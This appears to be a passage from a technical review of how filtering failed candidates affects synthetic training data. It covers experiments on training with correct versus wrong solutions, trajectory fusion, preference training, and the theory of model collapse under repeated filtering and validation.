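Discarding failed candidates removes mistakes from a training set, but it also makes the set smaller and shifts it towards easy items. Removing mistakes should help a model trained on the data, while the smaller size and the shift could hurt it. A fair test of filtering has to separate these effects, but most published comparisons only partly do so.

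### Failed solutions to programming problems

For *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 solve competitive programming problems. They ran unit tests on 445,618 of its solutions, and about a third passed. They then fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct: one on all of these solutions, one on those that passed, and one on an equal number that failed. The table shows how each version scored on two programming benchmarks.

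| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on failed solutions beat the one trained on passing solutions by 5.3 points, or about 15 of the 279 problems. On CodeContests, the two models scored almost the same.

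This does not show that wrong code is better training data than right code. The unfiltered set may have done best because it is almost three times as large as the other two. Ahmad and colleagues found that scores were still rising when they had scaled their data to 736,000 solutions. Size can't explain the gap between the passing and failing sets, but difficulty can, because the failed solutions came from harder problems. In the running example, if each item gets one attempt, hard items make up 0.35% of the passing candidates and 23% of the failing ones, so comparing passes with failures also compares easy problems with hard ones.

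Two further training runs would have separated the causes. One would use a random third of the unfiltered set, to hold size equal, and the other would use passing and failing solutions to the same problems, to hold difficulty equal. Without them, the experiment supports only the conclusion that, for this generator and student, filtering did more harm by making the dataset smaller and easier than it did good by removing wrong programs.

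Ahmad and colleagues released their full dataset of 736,712 Python solutions without filtering for correctness, but they did remove responses that had no code block or whose code did not parse. A model trained on malformed output would presumably learn to produce it, so the case against filtering for correctness doesn't apply to filtering for format.

### Verified answers compared with random ones

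OpenThoughts, an open project to build training data for reasoning models, ran a test that controlled better for training set size. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,000 experiments that varied one step of the project's pipeline at a time. The project trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 31,600 examples each version of the pipeline produced, and scored the resulting models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

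To test answer filters, they generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 from what was left. Every filtered set therefore had the same size, and a random half of the answers served as the control. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers. These are the results for mathematics questions:

| Filter | Examples | All eight benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
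| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Remove answers not in English | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 64.5 |

Verification lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points compared with picking answers at random. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the gap is about 2.4 times its own standard error. This is only moderate evidence of harm, because the table compares several filters, but there is no sign of a benefit. The verifier may have rejected mainly answers to hard questions, or it may have rejected good answers, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

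For code, the best filter was a classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from those of the weaker GPT-4o-mini. For science, it was a rule that kept the longest answers. Neither checks whether an answer is right. In all three subjects, training on every answer did about as well as using the best filter, so Guha and colleagues skipped answer filtering when they built their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. The unfiltered run had twice as many examples as the others, but this is still the relevant comparison for a team that has already paid for its answers and must decide whether to discard any.

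The project had earlier taken the opposite approach. In Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, DeepSeek-R1 answered 173,000 questions, and unit tests and a judging model then removed about a third of the answers. The Hugging Face model page *OpenThinker-32B-Unverified* gives scores for models trained with and without this filtering.

| Model size | Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 I | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
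|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Verified, 114,000 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 84.4 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| 7B | Unverified, 173,000 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 83.0 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| 32B | Verified, 114,000 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 | 68.9 |
| 32B | Unverified, 173,000 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 69.2 |

Verification made no consistent difference to the small models' scores. At 32B, the model trained on verified data scored higher on both AIME tests, which are mathematics competitions for school students, even though its dataset was a third smaller. Bespoke Labs concludes that keeping answers that fail verification can harm performance. However, the two AIME tests have only 30 and 15 problems, so the gaps amount to about two problems and one and a half problems respectively. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, left AIME 2024 out of their evaluation because its results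 were so noisy. On the other three tests, the 32B models scored within about a point of each other.

For mathematics, Bespoke Labs found that a judging model with access to the reference answer accepted more solutions than a strict answer parser, and that models trained on the resulting data performed better. Some of the harm from filtering may therefore come from rejecting correct solutions, an error that a more lenient comparison can reduce.

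### Right and wrong solutions in sets of equal size

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of errors. They drew 64 solutions per problem and picked one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. This gave two training sets of equal size with many of the same problems. The table shows the accuracy of a student model, Gemma-2-2B, after training on solutions written by the larger Gemma-2-27B-IT or by people. Countdown problems, which involve combining three or four given numbers to reach a target number, have no human-written solutions.

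| Task | Human-written solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

Even model-written solutions with wrong answers made better training data than correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to style, because a similar model's text is closer to what the student model would write itself. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions brought them closer to that style and improved the results.

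The last two columns matter more for a pipeline that has to choose between its own passes and failures. Training on right answers gave higher scores than training on wrong ones on three of the four tasks, and more than double the score on Countdown. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also scored higher on Countdown with right answers, at 38% against 21% and 34% against 18%. A Countdown solution needs an exact sequence of operations, so a model can learn little about reaching the target from an attempt that misses it.

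GSM8K is the exception, but the two sets were also least comparable there. The generator made so few mistakes that Chandra and colleagues found only 594 problems with a wrong solution, which they compared with correct solutions to 594 problems drawn at random. The wrong solutions therefore probably came from harder problems, as in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues. Each accuracy is the best that the student reached at any point in training, which inflates the figures in every column.

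### Why a wrong solution can still teach something

A solution with a wrong answer is often mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the generator's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with the right answer. These samples are tiny, but they fit the evidence in the section on validator mistakes that a matching answer is a poor indicator of sound reasoning.

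To test how much error a student model tolerates, one experiment mixed MATH solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that the generator was instructed to get wrong throughout, using invented formulas and false lemmas.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training the student only on flawed solutions lowered its score below the 12% it had before any training. Training on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, about the same as training on a mix in which a quarter of the solutions were flawed. The effect of training on failures depends on how wrong they are, which a pass/fail check does not record.

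A much larger comparison found that training on wrong answers instead of right ones reduced accuracy only slightly. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong solutions. They trained four student models on each set, with two different loss functions. Across five mathematics benchmarks, students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on right ones. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which, with the standard loss, scored 26.7% after training on wrong solutions and 29.2% after training on right ones.

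Yu and colleagues argue that the students were learning to work through a problem in steps, and that this matters more than the particular facts. One of their example problems is a product of fractions in which nearly all terms cancel. The wrong solution starts the index at 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2 instead of 502, but it uses the same pattern to cancel the terms as the correct solution.

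They also tested their students on the training problems. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. This suggests that the student had not simply memorised the wrong answers, which should have made it do badly on these problems.

Their detailed results suggest another reason errors mattered so little. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 6.9% of benchmark problems in an average attempt, but it solved 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on right solutions raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on wrong solutions raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. Training mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and a nearly correct demonstration may be enough for that.

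The sets were not matched for difficulty, so harder problems could have offset some of the harm from errors. Yu and colleagues also point out that a competent generator wrote the wrong solutions and that many were nearly correct. They expect their conclusion to hold for local errors but not for reasoning that breaks down completely, which agrees with Chandra and colleagues' findings.

### How much the missing hard items matter

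If errors do little harm, the main drawback of filtering could be the loss of hard items. Tong and colleagues' gains from a more balanced mix, described in the previous section, support this. So does another experiment in which Guha and colleagues filtered questions instead of answers. Keeping the code questions that a model rated hardest raised average scores by about 6 points over a random choice of questions, and keeping the mathematics questions with the longest responses raised them by about 4. A retry loop with a cap shifts the mix toward easier questions.

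A student model trained without these items may not learn to reason for longer on harder problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), filtering 1,000 reasoning traces for correct answers left 421 and removed mainly long traces on difficult problems. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A model trained on all 1,000 traces reasoned for longer on harder problems, but one trained on the 421 largely did not. The second model also had less than half as much data, so the loss of long traces may not fully explain the difference.

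Other results suggest that a student model can do without hard items. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions to 444 problems and the 14B model on solutions to 643, using only problems that each model could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Both models came close to versions trained on a similar number of solutions to 3,000 randomly chosen problems. In a separate test, 500 problems with 128 sampled solutions each worked as well as 16,000 problems with four each. This test provides weaker evidence about selection bias, because both sets were drawn at random from the same collection and so had a similar range of difficulty.

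*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) went further and used only questions that the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had solved in all eight attempts. On long sums, fine-tuning the student on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy from 10.6% to 19.4%, but only to 14.6% when the training sums were also shorter than the test sums. On GSM8K, the same method raised its accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.1%. Easy questions helped the student apply a method more reliably, but helped very little where it was already fairly reliable.

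The student model's earlier training may explain much of the disagreement, and Tong and colleagues explained the small gains of their stronger models the same way. If Yu and colleagues' student models had already learned the relevant mathematics, they mainly needed to learn how to reason at length, and easy problems can teach that. A model that has to learn new material from the dataset could lose more when hard problems are missing. This is an inference from studies that used different models and data, and none of them tested it directly.

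### Reasons to leave unsolved items out

Some unsolved items should be discarded. Questions with a wrong answer key or a missing condition rarely pass, so they build up among the discards at a rate that depends on the retry cap. Suppose 2% of the items are broken and can never pass, while the other 98% follow the running example.

| Cap K | Share of all items discarded | Broken share of the discards |
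|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.8% | 13% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 23% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 61% |

After five attempts, the pipeline discards about seven sound items for every broken one. After 100, most of the items it discards are broken. It is therefore reasonable to assume that unsolved items are mostly bad data only after many attempts. If an item's answer key is wrong, fixing the key is more useful than discarding the item.

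An item may also be sound but too hard for the student model to benefit from yet. *EmbodiedMind* leaves never-solved samples out of fine-tuning for this reason, then brings them back for reinforcement learning. If the model still fails on a sample, the pipeline returns it to a queue and retries it later, until the model masters it or it reaches a limit on repeats. Fine-tuning needs a good example to imitate, which these samples lack, but reinforcement learning can use them as soon as the model occasionally succeeds.

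Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for dropping unsolved items, though it comes from reinforcement learning. They studied Reinforce, a basic method that trains a model to make correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, using four responses per prompt. With Llama-3.2-3B-instruct, removing prompts whose four responses were all wrong improved the reward more than any other single change they tried. Removing prompts whose four responses were all correct did not help much.

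| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | Llama-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce without all-wrong and all-correct prompts | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the average reward for a prompt from the reward of each response. If all four responses are wrong, every difference is zero and the prompt has no effect on training. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it cancels such prompts. This is hard to reconcile with one of their own variants, which only subtracts the average. It also cancels all-wrong prompts, but it did not improve the reward.

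The finding carries over to synthetic data only in part. When all four responses to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce pushes the model away from them without showing it anything better, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that this gives noisy and misleading updates. In a fine-tuning pipeline, a discarded item has no effect. The result is therefore a reason not to use failures as negative examples without a success to compare them with, but it does not show that hard items are worthless. The filter in Reinforce is also temporary, since it depends on the model's current responses and a prompt dropped now can count later once the model has improved. A retry loop usually never returns to an item it has discarded.

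### Early gains and less varied output

Xiong and colleagues also compared GRPO with RAFT, which repeats rejection sampling fine-tuning in rounds, each time on new responses from the current model. An improved version, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model while it trains on a batch and limits the size of each update. It averaged 56.1% with the Qwen model and 27.6% with the Llama model, only slightly below GRPO in the table above.

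RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ model fell much faster than that of the GRPO model. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model with low entropy writes nearly the same thing every time. Xiong and colleagues argue that such a model rarely tries a new line of reasoning and so stops finding better ones.

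Xiong and colleagues also stabilised the Llama model's entropy without training on failures, by raising the upper limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. This change improved RAFT++ in later rounds.

Hiss and colleagues' student models show a milder sign of the same effect after one round of fine-tuning. Training on short sums raised accuracy per attempt from 10.6% to 14.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts went from 51.5% to 51.0%. The student became more consistent without solving a wider range of problems. This matters most if the student generates the next dataset, because retries help only when attempts differ.

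### Learning from rejected candidates

A pipeline can use its failures without presenting them as good examples. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* proposes trajectory fusion, which builds a single training example from one or more failed attempts, each followed by a short remark that something went wrong, and then a correct solution. The student trains on the whole text, including the mistakes, with the usual loss.

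The number of failed attempts to include is

min(k_max, ⌊α × r × u⌋)

where r is the share of the generator's 16 solutions that were wrong, u is the number of different wrong answers, α is a constant, and k_max is an upper limit. Suppose α = 1 and 12 of the 16 solutions are wrong. If they give five different answers, the formula yields ⌊0.75 × 5⌋ = 3 failed attempts, as long as k_max allows it. If all 12 give the same answer, it yields none, and the example contains only the correct solution, as in ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning.

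The comparison is unusually well controlled because the baseline used the same problems and correct solutions, without the failed attempts. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Problems | Correct solutions only | Trajectory fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
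| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

The mix of items was the same, so it can't explain the gains. Length could explain part of them, because fused examples contain more text, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. With the same number of failed attempts, choosing attempts with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for attempts that repeated the most common wrong answer. Raising the upper limit on failed attempts from one to four also helped, but raising it to six did not.

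Trajectory fusion helps the student learn more from the hard problems that remain in the dataset, but it does not improve coverage. Each fused trajectory must end with a correct solution, so the method drops every problem that the generator did not solve within its allowed attempts.

Simply adding failures to the training data can help when successes are scarce. Yu and colleagues added five times as many wrong solutions to a set of 512 correct ones, which raised a small student model's accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. However, the larger set had six times as much data, and a fairer test would have compared it with a set built by spending the same effort on finding more correct solutions. The result is still useful for pipelines that cannot find more.

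Preference training uses failures as negative examples. Its best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. A retry loop produces such a pair, without extra sampling, whenever an item fails before it passes. But negative examples do not guarantee an improvement. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, the Qwen model reached 48.8% with repeated rounds of DPO and 52.3% with plain RAFT, which trains only on successes.

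How much a student gains from preference pairs depends heavily on what ranks the two responses. Hiss and colleagues applied DPO to pairs of correct GSM8K solutions that differed only in quality, so a pass/fail check could not have ranked them. When a stronger model ranked the solutions, the student's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5%, although fine-tuning on correct solutions had barely changed it. When the student ranked its own solutions, its accuracy reached 69.3%. Random ranking left its accuracy unchanged.

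### When filtering is likely to help

The strength of the generator affects what the filter removes. A strong generator's failures tend to be near misses, and training on them does a student little harm. A weak generator produces more solutions that are wrong throughout, and these did clear harm in Chandra and colleagues' experiment. Yu and colleagues repeated their comparison with two other generators, Gemma3-12B-it and Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. Training on wrong solutions never lowered scores by more than about two points, but all of these generators were competent at the task. No study here varied the generator from weak to strong on the same problems, so how weak a generator must be before its failures become harmful is unknown.

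The benefit of filtering also depends on the task. Filtering helped most on Countdown, where a small error ruins the whole solution, and least on school mathematics, where most of a failed solution can still be sound. By the same reasoning, it should matter a great deal when the model is meant to learn the content of the data itself. A patient record with the wrong diagnosis, for example, contains no sound method to make up for the error. The experiments on wrong solutions all used reasoning or programming problems, so they don't justify skipping validation for other kinds of data.

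Whether filtering appears to help also depends on the sizes of the datasets compared. A larger unfiltered set may do better only because of its size. That is a good reason to keep the failures if the generation budget is already spent, but not if the pipeline can replace each failure with another success. If failures cluster on hard items, a filter can also raise the quality of individual examples and still make the dataset worse. A team can test this with three training runs of equal size: one on accepted examples, one on a random sample of all candidates, and one on accepted examples drawn so that each kind of item has the same share as in the random sample. The gap between the second and third runs measures the effect of errors, and the gap between the first and third measures the effect of the changed mix of items.

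## Filtering repeated over several generations of models

Some teams train a model on filtered output, use that model to generate the next dataset, then filter and train again. STaR and RAFT work this way. A shift that does little harm in one dataset can grow over the rounds, because each round generates its data with a model that earlier filtering has changed.

### How differences in acceptance compound

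Suppose the model writes whole examples, including the questions, and training reproduces the accepted data exactly. Let P_0(x) be the share of type x in the first model's output and a(x) its acceptance rate. After t rounds, the share of type x is proportional to

P_0(x) × a(x)^t

Suppose two types are equally common and both valid, but have acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, so the split is 60 to 40 after one round, 88 to 12 after five and 98 to 2 after ten.

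This calculation assumes constant acceptance rates, which isn't always realistic. If a validator always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, a model that copied the accepted data exactly would write only text that passes. Both types would then always pass from the second round on, and the split would stay at 60 to 40. The drift continues only if failures recur, which can happen because the verdicts vary, as with a judging model that samples its answers, or because training changes the mix of types without removing the faults that led to rejection.

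The effect of repeated filtering also depends on where the items come from. STaR reused the same questions each round, so the accepted mix depended on the current model's pass probabilities and not on which questions had passed before. If the model also writes the questions, each round's accepted mix becomes the next round's starting mix. In the running example with K = 5, if pass probabilities stayed the same, hard items would fall from 10% of the mix to 1.1% after one round, 0.11% after two, and about one in 880,000 after five.

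Retries slow the drift if the pipeline retries the type it first drew. With three attempts, acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.999 and 0.936, and the split after five rounds is only 58 to 42. If each retry can switch to the other type, retries don't affect the drift.

### Model collapse without a filter

Repeated training can reduce variety even if every candidate passes. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rare parts of the original distribution, an effect known as model collapse. Sampling error is enough to cause it. A type that makes up 1% of a model's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a dataset of 100 examples. If it is absent, a model trained only on that dataset cannot recover it.

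Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) restate the mathematical version of model collapse in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Each round draws n samples from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them, and discards the old data. Each round's variance estimate is correct on average, but it equals the previous variance multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. The product of many such factors usually shrinks, so the variance goes to zero over many rounds. With about 100 samples per round, it typically falls by about 1% per round.

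Larger datasets slow this collapse, and keeping the old data prevents it. If every round adds its samples to a pool that includes the original real data, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of its original value, or 98% for n = 100. But larger datasets do not offset the effect of unequal acceptance rates, because the compounding formula holds even with unlimited data. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) also cautions that the results on model collapse concern the reuse of data, not correctness filtering alone.

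### The case for verification

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that a validator can prevent collapse, even an imperfect one. In their theoretical model, every input has one of two labels, and the generator gets a share e of them wrong. The validator passes right labels with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if

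e < s / (s + f)

and always wrong if e is above that threshold. At the threshold, right and wrong labels are equally common among those accepted, so the classifier in effect learns whichever is in the majority. With s = 1 and f = 0.05, the generator could be wrong 95% of the time and still produce useful training data.

A generator can't always check its own answers. In one experiment, a small transformer trained to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices was right 20.2% of the time with one answer per matrix. With 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate the model rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator. Keeping only answers that passed an exact check nearly doubled the accuracy.

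This is good evidence that verification can stop errors from building up, but it leaves out the loss of variety, because each input in the theorem has only one correct label and so there are no alternative valid outputs to lose. The theorem and the experiments also cover only one round of retraining.

### Convergence towards the validator

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse repeated rounds of filtering and refitting in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their theoretical model is linear regression, which estimates the coefficients that link inputs to a noisy output. The validator has its own estimate of these coefficients and accepts a synthetic data point if the output is close enough to the validator's prediction. Each round then fits new coefficients to the accepted points alone.

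The simplest case is estimating a single average from n₀ real measurements, with noise of standard deviation 1. The program generates new measurements around its estimate, keeps those inside the validator's interval, and averages the n₁ that remain. With real data only, the mean squared error is 1/n₀. After one filtered round, it is approximately

v/n₁ + b² + (v² + bc)/n₀

Here b, v and c are the mean, variance and third central moment (a measure of lopsidedness) of the noise around the true average, cut off at the ends of the interval. The first term is sampling noise, which disappears with enough synthetic data. The second is bias, which arises if the interval isn't centred on the truth. The third is mostly the remaining error from the real data, which is smaller than before because v is below 1. Theorem 3.1 sums terms of this form over every direction in the regression data. One round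 of filtering therefore helps if it removes more variance than it adds bias.

Suppose there are 100 real measurements, unlimited synthetic ones, and a validator that accepts anything within 1 of its centre. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the squared error with real data only.

| Distance of the validator's centre from the truth | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
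|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.0 |

In the middle row, the first round improves the estimate, but the second makes it worse than it was with no synthetic data. A team that tested only one round before automating the loop would wrongly expect further rounds to help.

Theorem 4.1 explains the last column. Each round shrinks the gap between the model's estimate and the validator's by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit from round to round, the model converges to the validator's estimate, which Yi and colleagues call the validator's "knowledge center". A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

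This works only if the interval has both a lower and an upper limit. Yi and colleagues also prove that with only an upper limit, the estimated average keeps reaching new lows without bound. A maximum output length is one such filter. Suppose a model's answers average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, and the pipeline rejects anything above 1,024. If each new model learns the average length of the accepted answers and the standard deviation stays at 300, the average falls to about 550 tokens after one round and 440 after five.

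Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The validator was a network trained on up to 60,000 real images to tell real images from generated ones. With the strongest validator, the generator improved rapidly and then levelled off at an FID of 21.2. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images reached 17.6. Without a filter, quality deteriorated badly, and with weak validators it levelled off early or got worse.

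The validator was trained on up to 120 times as many real images as the generator, so the loop passed on information the generator lacked. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but brought no improvement. The experiment kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because easily generated digits would otherwise have dominated the accepted data. This fixed the digit mix, so the results can't show how far it would have drifted without this step.

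A second measure, based on how well the model accounts for real test images, improved for about the first 10 to 15 rounds and later got worse. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round changed the speed of convergence but led to nearly the same final value, as the theorem predicts.

### Filters that favour some valid outputs

Some filters choose among valid outputs. Image services often show a user several pictures, and the one the user picks may enter later training sets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this by assuming that the user picks one of C candidates with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward.

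For large C, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r and rescales. The compounding formula therefore applies with e^r in place of the acceptance rate, and a reward difference of 0.41 between two outputs has the same effect as acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.6. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, provided the first model could produce them. A small C slows this process, because one round can multiply a probability by at most C.

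A reward can change a type's share even when it doesn't refer to that type. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so their shares moved further apart with each round. When two thirds of the training data in each round was real, the shares stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

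The two-type example shows roughly how much real data this takes. Suppose a fixed fraction of each round's training data is real and split equally between the two types.

| Real share of each round's data | Split after five rounds | Split in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 to 12 | 100 to 0 |
| 10% | 80 to 20 | 87 to 13 |
| 20% | 73 to 27 | 76 to 24 |
| 50% | 59 to 41 | 59 to 41 |

Even a small amount of real data keeps the rarer type from disappearing, but restoring roughly the intended mix takes a lot of it. Ferbach and colleagues' general guarantee limits how far the model can move from the real data, but its condition is stricter. With four candidates per choice, it applies only if curated data makes up less than a quarter of each round.

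Real data is also a weaker defence if someone manipulates the filter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found on CIFAR-10 that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from deliberately harmful filtering. All of these calculations assume that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses users whose tastes change along with the model's output, and finds that their preferences can drift.

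### Validators with only part of the data

Qiao and colleagues examine a validator that favours some outputs because its data is incomplete. Hospitals or banks often can't pool their records, so each may have to check synthetic data against its own. A hospital that treats few children could then reject accurate synthetic records of children because they differ from most of its own records.

Their main theorem again uses normal distributions. In each round, the filter selects a fixed share of the samples, those nearest to a local target, and adds them to the pool. Keeping all the old data would prevent collapse if there were no filter, but with the filter the average moves to the local target and the variance falls to zero at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds. The proof assumes a single target and a starting point close enough to it.

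In simulations, the same thing happened with other distributions. The table gives the spread after 200 rounds of 300 samples each, as a percentage of the original spread.

| Starting distribution | Old data kept, no filter | Old data kept, local filter | Old data replaced, no filter | Old data replaced, local filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, wider in some directions | 96% | 7% | 42% | 0% |
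| Clusters of unequal size | 103% | 14% | 64% | 0% |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 98% | 2% | 223% | 0% |

The loss under the local filter still occurred when the samples per round increased from 100 to 500, so small datasets did not cause it.

The results of the image experiments are less clear. Qiao and colleagues divided real images unevenly among ten parties. In each round they generated 200,000 images and kept 50,000. After the first model, they used the real images only as references. The table gives recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, after ten rounds.

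| How images were selected | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Nearest to the local average | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the local covariance | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shared reference, averaged over parties | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Shared references, one per party | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Local selection clearly reduced variety only with the first of the two local filters on CIFAR-10. On faces, both filters gave much more variety than random selection. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces share so much structure that even a biased sample is a useful guide. On STL-10, the local filters did slightly better than random selection on recall but worse on FID (111 and 131, compared with 95).

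The last two rows show the proposed remedy, which uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that samples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The parties exchange artificial datasets that lie partway between their real data and a common starting point, and refine them over several rounds without sending any real records. In one version, a server averages these datasets into a single reference for scoring candidates. In the other, each party gets its own reference, and the selection method gives less credit for a candidate if a party already has many similar ones. Separate references worked better when the parties' data differed most, presumably because averaging blurs the differences. However, the single reference can be reused when the synthetic data changes.

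Exchanging synthetic datasets makes real records harder to reconstruct, but guaranteeing privacy requires added noise. The method also can't restore a group that is missing from every party's data.

### Why the theorems disagree

Yi and colleagues prove that repeated filtering can make a model converge to the truth, while Qiao and colleagues prove that it destroys variety. These results can both hold because the two analyses treat the spread of outputs differently. In Yi and colleagues' regression, every round adds noise of the same known size, so the spread can't shrink. Qiao and colleagues re-estimate the spread each round, partly from data that the filter has already narrowed.

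The filters also differ, because Yi and colleagues' theorem uses a fixed standard, while Qiao and colleagues keep a fixed share of the samples. Suppose each round refits a normal distribution to the accepted samples alone, and both filters begin by accepting the quarter nearest to the centre. Under the fixed standard, more samples pass as the model narrows, and the standard deviation after three rounds is 14% of its original value. If the filter keeps the nearest quarter every time, it is 0.6% after three rounds. A pipeline that takes the top-scoring share of each batch should therefore lose variety faster than one with a fixed standard.

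The effect of filtering also depends on what the validator checks against. An answer key adds information that the generator lacks, and it shouldn't favour one correct method over another. A judging model trained on one hospital's notes may also add information, but it can mark notes as wrong just because they differ from its training data. Fresh real data limits the damage only if it includes the kinds of records the validator tends to reject, so more records from the same hospital wouldn't help.

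### Measurements on language models

All the theorems above concern simple statistical models or idealised training that copies its data exactly. There are fewer experiments on language models, and most used small or old models.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) provides evidence that fresh data matters. It repeatedly fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. With no real data after the start, the variety of word sequences fell almost to zero. Including a modest share of real text in each round kept that variety stable. The experiment used no validator, so it tested ordinary model collapse.

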